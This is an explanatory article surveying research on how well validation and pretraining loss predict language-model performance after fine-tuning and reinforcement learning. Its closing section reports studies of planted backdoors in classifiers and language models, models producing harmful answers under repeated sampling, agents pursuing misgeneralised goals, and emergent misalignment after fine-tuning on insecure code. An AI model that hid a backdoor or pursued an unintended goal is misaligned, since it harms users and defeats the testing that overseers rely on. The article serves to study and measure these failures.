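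Rewriting the retrieved passages seems to improve the predictions. Across various published models, the curve based on the rewritten texts typically missed scores on knowledge benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for the passages without rewriting and 8.5 points for the benchmark questions with their correct answers filled in. Models may differ in their familiarity with particular questions or formats, which would make the loss on the questions themselves less informative.

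Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their validation texts are still derived from the benchmarks whose scores they predict. They also measured loss per token with each model's own tokeniser, which makes comparisons between model families less exact. Their experiment on changing data used only one training run, so it is unclear how well the method would handle larger changes.

### When accuracy rises and loss gets worse

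Validation loss can also get worse while accuracy improves during a single run. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss fell and then rose, the usual sign of overfitting, but its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving.

A language model's loss can rise without its multiple-choice score falling, because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to the actual text, while the score depends only on which option gets the highest probability. Suppose that early in training, the right answer to a question has a loss of 10 nats and the wrong answer 10.5. Later the losses are 12 and 14. The model now gives both answers a lower probability, but the right answer has become more probable relative to the wrong one.

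A model answers more questions correctly when the average gap between its loss on wrong options and its loss on right options is larger. If the gaps across questions follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 nats, an average gap of 0.5 nats gives 60% accuracy and an average gap of 2 nats gives 84%. Ni and colleagues found this pattern when they measured both losses throughout training. Both eventually rose, but the loss on wrong options rose faster, so the gap widened. This happened whether the training text came from the same source as the validation text or a different one.

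They suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about some pieces of text. A few very confident errors can raise the average loss sharply without changing which answer the model ranks highest. In a related experiment with three grades of web text, benchmark scores improved with the quality of the training data, but the model trained on the medium grade had the lowest validation loss.

When the researchers repeated a dataset of only 500 million tokens 192 times, benchmark performance eventually fell, but much later than the validation loss began to rise. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss can therefore be too early for the best multiple-choice accuracy, but a rising loss may still be an early sign that performance will fall.

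Methods that prevent overfitting usually improve both validation loss and benchmark accuracy. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. They varied the task by replacing some input tokens at random, reversing texts, or having the model predict a token further ahead. All seven modified versions in their final comparison had lower validation loss than the standard model and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks.

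Within this group, loss was less useful for choosing the best model. The model with the lowest loss (3.79) averaged 42.9% accuracy, while the most accurate model averaged 43.3% with the fourth-lowest loss (3.87). Across all eight models, the rank correlation between low loss and high accuracy is about 0.6, but the accuracy scores are noisy. One of the five benchmarks, COPA, has only 100 questions, and its sampling error alone can move the average by about one percentage point, more than the 0.4-point gap between those two models.

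### One attempt or many

When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, a model can make several attempts and keep the best one. Two models with equal loss can then have different success rates, and the difference depends on the number of attempts. For example, model A might give the right answer a probability of 0.1 on every question, while model B gives it 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.02 on the other half.

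Their average losses on the right answers are equal:

A: −ln 0.1 = 2.30

B: ½(−ln 0.5 − ln 0.02) = ½(0.69 + 3.91) = 2.30

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging over the questions gives these success rates:

| Attempts per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 | 41% | 53% |
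| 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 67% |

Model B is better with up to eight attempts, and model A with more. Extra attempts help B little because it solves its easier questions within the first few and rarely solves the harder ones.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that captures this difference. Let p(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the data source, and q(y | x) its probability under the model. For a budget of N attempts, the coverage profile is

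Cov(N) = the share of responses drawn from the source for which p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

A lower value is better because fewer of the source's responses are then too improbable for the model to find in about N attempts. If the source always gives the right answer, the ratio is 10 for every question under model A, while under model B it is 2 for half of the questions and 50 for the rest. With N = 5, the coverage profile is 100% for A and 50% for B. With N = 20, it is 0% for A and still 50% for B.

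KL divergence averages ln(p/q), so it combines the easy and hard cases into one number. The coverage profile counts how often p/q exceeds a chosen limit. Chen and colleagues compared the two measures on models trained to solve problems about graphs (networks of connected points). KL divergence kept improving throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well when models had a few attempts at a problem, but coverage predicted it better when they had many. With many attempts, the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence also did worse than the one chosen by a method designed to favour good coverage.

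A low enough divergence does guarantee good coverage. For N above e (about 2.72), the researchers prove that

Cov(N) ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

where KL is the divergence for the whole response. The guarantee becomes weak for long responses, because the divergences of the individual tokens add up. A model with a divergence of only 0.01 nats per token has a total of 5 nats over 500 tokens. For N = 100, the limit is then 5/3.6, which is above 1 and therefore says nothing. Guaranteeing a coverage profile below 10% would take about 10²² attempts.

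Actual coverage can be much better than this limit. In the graph task, the final divergence grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not get worse. For a simpler example, suppose an outcome occurs once in 1,000 cases and never appears in the training sample, so the model gives it a probability of zero. The expected loss is infinite, but the coverage profile is at most 0.1% for any N of 2 or more, because that outcome is the only one the model fails to cover.

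Chen and colleagues also prove that training to predict the next token can improve coverage faster than cross-entropy, which may explain why a model with a high total loss can still succeed when given several attempts. Their theory assumes that the source of the training data produces good answers to the task with reasonable probability. It also connects coverage to later reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

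Developers usually cannot calculate the coverage profile for real text, because the source's true probabilities are unknown. When answers can be checked, they can measure how often a model succeeds within different numbers of attempts. Yandex reports that its model solved 60.4% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, compared with 51.9% for another developer's model, Qwen3.5-35B. With eight attempts, the figures were 82.9% and 82.1%, so the difference fell from 8.5 percentage points to 0.8.

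## When pretraining loss predicts the result of further training

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it, and many then use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Choosing a pretrained model by its validation loss makes sense only if the model with the lowest loss is still the best after this further training.

During further training, a model may learn the new task poorly or lose abilities it had before. Researchers call this loss forgetting, and they call a model's capacity to learn from further training its plasticity. Some experiments measure plasticity, some measure forgetting, and some use a score that combines the two.

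### Two networks that fill in a missing bracket

Earlier researchers had found that models of different designs could have the same pretraining loss but perform differently on later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can also happen with models of the same design. One of its examples uses strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order. The network must predict whether a hidden bracket is opening or closing. Counting is enough, because if the visible brackets include one more opening bracket than closing ones, the hidden one must be closing.

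A network can check whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets with two neurons, one that outputs how many extra opening brackets there are and one that outputs how many extra closing brackets there are. Another network could use many neurons with random weights and combine their outputs to give the right answer for every string. Both networks have a pretraining loss of zero.

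The new task is to calculate the surplus in a random string of brackets, where it can be large. The two counting neurons already provide this number, so the first network needs only a few labelled examples to adjust its output weights. The random neurons are unrelated to this task.

The networks also differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their weights. Only one counting neuron is active at a time, but many random neurons are active together and their contributions largely cancel. If a network produces an output of 1 by subtracting 100 from 101, a 1% increase in the larger number roughly doubles the output, whereas the same increase in a single neuron that outputs 1 changes the output by only 1%.

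Liu and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They proved that, after n labelled examples, the flattest network with zero pretraining loss solves the new task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% for ten examples. The proof covers only a one-layer transformer on this task.

### Three ways to reach the same loss

Liu and colleagues generated text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate, because the entropy of ordinary text is unknown. For a randomly generated grammar, the minimum possible loss was 3.196 nats. They pretrained transformers to fill in hidden words, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to identify grammatical categories. The classifier's sentences came from the same source as the pretraining text, so a change of source can't explain the results.

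They reached nearly the same loss in three ways:

1. They continued training after the loss had settled, and accuracy on the new tasks kept rising.
2. They used larger models, which raised accuracy by up to 6.9% on the grammar data.
3. They added a training objective designed to make the model worse at new tasks without raising its pretraining loss.

The table compares the third method with ordinary training. The classifier in the last row received the true word probabilities instead of a model's internal activity.

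| Input to the classifier | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Model trained to transfer badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The classifier did worst when the predictions were perfect. The ordinary model's predictions were slightly less accurate, so its advantage must come from how its internal activity represents the sentence.

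Flatter models, meaning those with a lower Hessian trace, did better in all three comparisons. On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.01 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model trained to transfer badly had a trace of 19.34 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As model size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Training can continue to flatten a model after it reaches the minimum loss, because text is unpredictable. Even a perfect model gives the actual next word a probability below 100%, so each batch still pushes the weights in some direction. These random pushes are largest in the directions where the loss curves most. Liu and colleagues proved that, with a very small learning rate, the pushes gradually move the weights towards flatter solutions with the same loss.

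These experiments show that pretraining loss can fail to predict later performance, but not how often this happens in practice. They used artificial text and models whose loss was close to the minimum, and one of the models was built to fail. Each method could also have changed something other than flatness that affects transfer.

### From sharpness to forgetting

The reason to expect sharpness to matter is more direct for forgetting. If pretraining ended near a minimum, fine-tuning raises the loss on general text by about half the squared distance the weights move, times the curvature of that loss in the direction they move. If the squared distance is 0.01, a curvature of 20 raises the loss by 0.1 nats and a curvature of 100 raises it by 0.5. Two models with equal pretraining loss could therefore move equally far in fine-tuning and forget very different amounts.

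In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 20 to 150 million parameters, using either the standard optimiser, AdamW, or sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat minima. At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights slightly uphill, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights.

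They fine-tuned the 60-million-parameter models on computer code and compared runs with the same fine-tuning loss. The loss on general text rose by about 0.1 with sharpness-aware pretraining and by about 0.5 with AdamW. Sharpness-aware models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so the advantage did not come simply from slower training. Among experiments on real text, this comparison is the closest to Liu and colleagues' equal-loss comparisons.

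The curvature formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining with AdamW or fine-tuning with a high learning rate, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. As expected, though, the sharpness-aware models had lower curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved them.

In a larger test, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens with each method. The sharpness-aware version averaged 42.9 on general benchmarks before fine-tuning, compared with 43.2 for the standard version. It then lost 31% less performance than the standard version after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less after fine-tuning on another and 35% less after fine-tuning on instructions. It had no advantage after fine-tuning on texts about music, although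 music was among the datasets with the largest gains in the small models.

Rounding each weight to 4 bits, which developers do to save memory, also degraded the sharpness-aware version 40% less than the other version. Rounding changes the weights without further training, so this result supports the view that the two versions differ in how well they tolerate changes to their weights.

### Too much pretraining

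Longer pretraining normally lowers the loss, but it can make a model worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) took copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several general benchmarks, which put it roughly level with a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

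The researchers found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the decline might still appear with much longer training.

Springer and colleagues also pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, the loss rose more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Extra pretraining lowered the final loss at first, but when the changes to the weights were large enough, the growing sensitivity eventually outweighed the benefit and the final loss began to rise.

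*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes this sensitivity to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Suppose the loss is ½hw², where h is its curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weight w to (1 − ηh)w. The weight approaches the minimum only if h is below 2/η. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the limit on curvature from 20 to 200. This limit applies only loosely to language models, whose optimisers are more complicated.

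In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, estimated sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues found the same rise in sharpness in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, but they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, which could reconcile the two findings, but neither experiment tested this.

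The learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects forgetting. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different rates. Among runs of the same model with equal fine-tuning loss, those with higher rates scored lower on general tasks. Their measurements suggest this is because larger steps change the model's representations more for the same improvement on the new task. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in representations but less than doubled the reduction in loss.

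It can also matter when a model learns an ability. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 135-million-parameter models on data containing different amounts of text about music. They then trained every model on music until its validation loss stopped improving, which left the models with almost equal losses on music. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining had forgotten less about music.

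These models had also seen more music in total. When Feng and colleagues kept the total amount of music fixed, moving more of it into pretraining raised the music loss before the chemistry stage but lowered it afterwards. In that experiment, choosing the model with the lowest loss before the chemistry stage would have been a mistake.

### Higher pretraining loss, better fine-tuned scores

If lowering the learning rate makes models sharper, keeping it constant might make them easier to fine-tune. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares a constant rate with several schedules that lower it. For the 8-billion-parameter models, each figure in the table is the difference from the best model trained with a falling rate. "Late" schedules keep the rate constant for most of the run.

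| Learning rate in pretraining | Pretraining validation loss | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| Linear fall to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine fall to zero | +0.008 | −0.1 |
| Cosine fall to 10% | +0.009 | −0.3 |
| Linear fall to 10% | +0.013 | −0.6 |
| Late fall to zero | +0.014 | −0.3 |
| Late fall to 10% | +0.019 | −0.8 |

Among the six models trained with a falling learning rate, pretraining loss predicts the fine-tuned score very well, with a rank agreement of 0.90 between low loss and high score. But the model trained with a constant learning rate had by far the highest loss and the best fine-tuned score. A developer who trusted the loss because it ranked the first six well could therefore reject the best model.

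The constant rate also gave the best fine-tuned average in the five other comparisons, which covered 1- and 8-billion-parameter models and up to 2.5 trillion training tokens. Its advantage ranged from 0.3 to 1.4 points. Each difference is small, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them because they all favour the constant rate.

Models with a falling rate ended up about two to three times as sharp. Across the 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation between sharpness and average fine-tuned score was −0.709. This is weak evidence that flatness improves fine-tuning. With one model for each of seven schedules, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. Yano and colleagues also did not match the models' pretraining losses, and the schedules could affect fine-tuning in other ways.

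Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar reversal when they varied weight decay. They pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning, everyday knowledge and safety. The reversal was clearest in 1-billion-parameter models trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Pretraining loss was 2.6088 with the standard weight decay of 0.1 and rose to 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0, but the two models with higher loss did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

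In these experiments, models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better after fine-tuning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same weight decay gave both the lowest pretraining loss and the best performance after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues treat the correlations as only suggestive because each group had at most ten models.

They examined three effects of higher weight decay that could each help a model adapt. It made sentiment and topic easier to read from the model's internal activity with a simple classifier. It also simplified the matrices that control attention, with a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halving the effective number of independent directions in one type of matrix. The third effect was a smaller gap between training and validation loss. They did not vary these effects separately to find out which one helped.

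The mismatch can also occur outside language. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), one model of electrical brain activity improved its pretraining loss from 6.214 to 6.079 over 20 passes through the data, while its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Models with different pretraining losses can also perform similarly after fine-tuning. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compared 16-million-parameter language models with clearly different pretraining perplexities and found that their benchmark scores after full fine-tuning were between 50.0 and 53.1.

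### When loss ranks fine-tuned models well

Loss is a better guide when developers measure it on the fine-tuning task itself. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, on four datasets from real business tasks. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, and whether they updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. An AI judge then scored each model's answers using criteria that the customers had approved.

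Within each combination of model and fine-tuning method, models with lower validation loss tended to give better answers. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 for Qwen with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for Qwen with LoRA. Two of the 16 separate comparisons were exceptions, and each had only eight models and a narrow range of losses.

Loss was much less useful for comparing model families. Across nine pretrained models, its correlation with answer quality before fine-tuning was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but gave worse answers.

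The researchers also estimated the Hessian trace, a measure of sharpness, from the size of the gradients. Among the pretrained models, the trace had a correlation of −0.90 with answer quality, but this shrank to about −0.15 after accounting for model size, because larger models had both lower traces and better answers. Among the fine-tuned models, the trace was a weaker predictor than loss in every group, and in one group sharper models did better.

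O'Neill and colleagues then compared pairs of fine-tuned models whose losses were within 0.01 nats of each other. The flatter model gave better answers in 57% to 77% of the pairs, depending on the group. The highest figure is 17 of 22 pairs, which would be unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent. But they were formed from only 32 models, so some pairs must have shared a model. The researchers concluded that considering flatness as well as loss doesn't reliably help in choosing a learning rate or batch size.

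Flatness predicted how well a fine-tuned model followed general instructions better than loss did. Across eight models trained with two optimisers, the correlation between the trace and this ability was −0.71, compared with −0.36 for loss. One of the optimisers, Muon, produced the flatter model and the better general score on all four datasets. When a separate experiment varied the number of passes through the data, sharper models did better on the fine-tuning task but worse on general instructions. Eight models is a small sample, and the choice of optimiser may affect more than flatness, but these results fit the idea that flatness mainly helps a model keep its existing abilities.

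### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss can also predict results after reinforcement learning, at least when the training recipe stays the same. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using chess, because a program can check every move. They pretrained models on human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. They then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

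The researchers combined different model sizes and amounts of pretraining in 36 runs and fitted this formula to the share of puzzles solved in one attempt:

score = f(loss) + g(size, tokens) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀C₀)

Here C is the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term gives the score at C₀, which depends on pretraining loss. The second term gives the gain from further reinforcement learning. If g is 0.1, each tenfold increase in C adds 10 percentage points to the score.

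Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation strengthened from −0.93 at the smallest reference amount to −0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted the scores from before reinforcement learning less accurately. Loss alone was also not enough to predict the whole learning curve, because the rate of improvement depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens. The correlation between the logarithm of that number and the slope was 0.84.

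The formula describes only the middle of that curve and fails once models have solved nearly all the puzzles. It also predicts only success with one attempt. Success within 16 attempts followed a different pattern, as reinforcement learning improved it little in the larger models and sometimes lowered it.

Shen and colleagues found a similar relationship in a 1-billion-parameter model trained largely on mathematical text. They fine-tuned 14 checkpoints from one pretraining run, taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and then applied reinforcement learning to each. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss reached higher scores, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster.

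The result of ordinary fine-tuning can also be predictable within one recipe. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that the reduction in test loss from fine-tuning follows a power law in the number of pretraining steps.

### Which differences might reconcile the results

Most of these experiments answer different questions, as a comparison of their designs shows:

| Work | Parameters | What the researchers varied | Loss compared | Result measured |
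|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2M–730M | Training length, size, objective | Pretraining, nearly equal | New tasks |
| Springer and colleagues | 15M–7B | Amount of pretraining | Pretraining, unequal | New tasks and existing abilities |
| Han and colleagues | 0.5B–4B | Weight decay in pretraining | Pretraining, unequal | New tasks |
| Yano and colleagues | 1B and 8B | Learning rate in pretraining | Pretraining, unequal | Mixture of both |
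| Rofin and colleagues | 1B–8B | Learning rate in fine-tuning, stage of pretraining | Fine-tuning, equal in some tests | Existing abilities |
| Watts and colleagues | 20M–1B | Optimiser and learning rate in pretraining | Pretraining, equal in some tests | Existing abilities |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 8B | Learning rate and batch size in fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, equal in some tests | New tasks, some existing abilities |
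| Shen and colleagues | 20M–1B | Size and amount of pretraining | Pretraining, unequal | Puzzles and mathematics |

O'Neill and colleagues measured validation loss after fine-tuning, when it already reflects how well the model adapted to the task. Yano and Han and their colleagues measured the loss of pretrained models, before that adaptation, so the reversals they found don't contradict O'Neill and colleagues' correlations. O'Neill and colleagues also say that their negative result for flatness does not bear on Liu and colleagues' claim, because a search over fine-tuning settings does not produce pretrained models with equal loss.

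The range of models also matters. Shen and colleagues' chess models differed greatly in size and training, so better models had much lower losses. The researchers did not compare optimisers, weight decay or learning-rate schedules at equal loss, and these choices produced most of the reversals. Their mathematics model also trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning began to fall only beyond about 2,500.

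Some of the disagreement about flatness may come from measuring new and existing abilities together. Yano and colleagues scored fine-tuned models by averaging their results on instruction following with their results on tests of knowledge and truthfulness, which depend partly on what a model learned in pretraining. A flatter model could get a higher average just by forgetting less during fine-tuning.

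Forgetting explains Han and colleagues' results less fully, because they tested the models on the same tasks they had fine-tuned them on. Better-organised representations could explain the advantage, as in the bracket example. But Han and colleagues did not measure sharpness, so it is unclear whether their models with high weight decay were also flatter.

It is also unclear why sharpness-aware training did not reduce forgetting after the larger model was fine-tuned on music, and whether models with many billions of parameters eventually suffer from overtraining. Watts and colleagues did not test whether flatter models keep their advantage under reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues did not compare pretrained models with equal loss and different sharpness, so their results can't answer this question either.

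## Behaviour that validation data do not exercise

A fine-tuned model can pass every test before release and still fail afterwards, because some failures are too rare to appear in the tests and others happen only in situations that the tests leave out.

### How much a clean test result proves

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of three" in drug trials, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient had.

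After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows for 3,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses would take 30 million tests without a failure. Like any guarantee from held-out data, the limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%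 of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

These percentages count a request even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. They also depend on an automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Such errors could inflate the percentages, although the much lower figure for Olmo suggests that they are not the whole explanation.

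Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also sampled from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the modification. If the modified model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 10% and the original gives it with probability 0.01%, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

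Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed the related problem that a model in use receives far more questions than its testers can try. They estimated the probability that each test question would produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones. In their formula, p is the probability for the riskiest question, and each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose p is one in a million with 100 questions and one in 10,000 with 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the formula predicts about 2.7 for 10,000 questions (p = 0.2%) and 1.8 for 100,000 (p = 1.7%).

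When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source, so it helps forecast rare failures but not failures in unfamiliar situations.

### Learning the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents, which are programs that choose actions, to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

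The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the intended one. New levels from the training source could not have revealed the problem, because the coin would be at the end of those too.

Their formal definition requires that the agent get a low reward and that its actions be easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of a system without one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that they never define a low reward. This matters in a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), in which a standard agent reached the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent reached it in 55.5%. The standard agent's result may not indicate partial success, because an agent can run into a coin by accident on its way to the end, and the small advantage may just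 reflect greater skill at avoiding obstacles.

A little variety in training can correct the goal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Correcting the goal took more variety in a maze game, where a mouse had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to the cheese. The mouse kept favouring the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

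*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one may not prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the two goals require different actions in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 in average reward. A training method that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could return this agent, which might receive no reward in a setting where the goals always conflict. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often.

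Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, a shortfall known as regret. If the agent's regret is at most 0.01 on the worst level, its average regret is at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels. In small grid-based games, existing methods that approximate this approach reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The approach requires a simulator that can produce the levels where the goals conflict, and a correct reward on those levels.

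### Behaviour that someone has planted

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, testing cannot find every bad behaviour if the person who trains the model is dishonest. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on the bank's held-out applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

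Their results rest on problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve:

| What the client can examine | Models covered | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| Weights and training data | Classifiers built from random wave-like features | Certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one layer of random neurons | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network |

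A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In the first case, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so the two classifiers have practically identical validation losses. In the other two cases, no efficient algorithm can distinguish an altered model from an honestly trained one, even with complete access to the weights.

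The results for clients who can see the weights cover simple learning methods, not large language models trained in the usual way. They also concern behaviour that someone planted deliberately, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that clients could instead verify the training process, including the source of its random numbers.

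*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a more limited attacker can't achieve the same secrecy. If the hidden rule enters the model only through the labels of its training examples, the model must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no planted rule both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction. But the defender needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the rule, and ordinary validation data may not contain any.

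### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Unwanted behaviour can also appear without anyone planting it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original evaluation relied on eight questions chosen after the fact. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

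Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 240 prompts. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned under both random seeds tested. Three others did so under just one seed.

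The size threshold may be specific to insecure code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 0% to 40.7%.

The misalignment usually appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant, so stopping early could prevent most of it. In one of the seven affected runs, though, the model had learned only 75% of the task at that checkpoint.

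Lower loss on the narrow task can therefore accompany worse behaviour outside it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment mostly increased as a model's loss on the narrow training data fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one 32-billion-parameter model, hoping to find runs with equally low loss but better behaviour. The apparent differences between runs shrank as the researchers sampled more answers, and no run was clearly better. In this experiment, loss predicted out-of-distribution behaviour well, but choosing the run with the lowest loss would have been a poor way to get a safe model.

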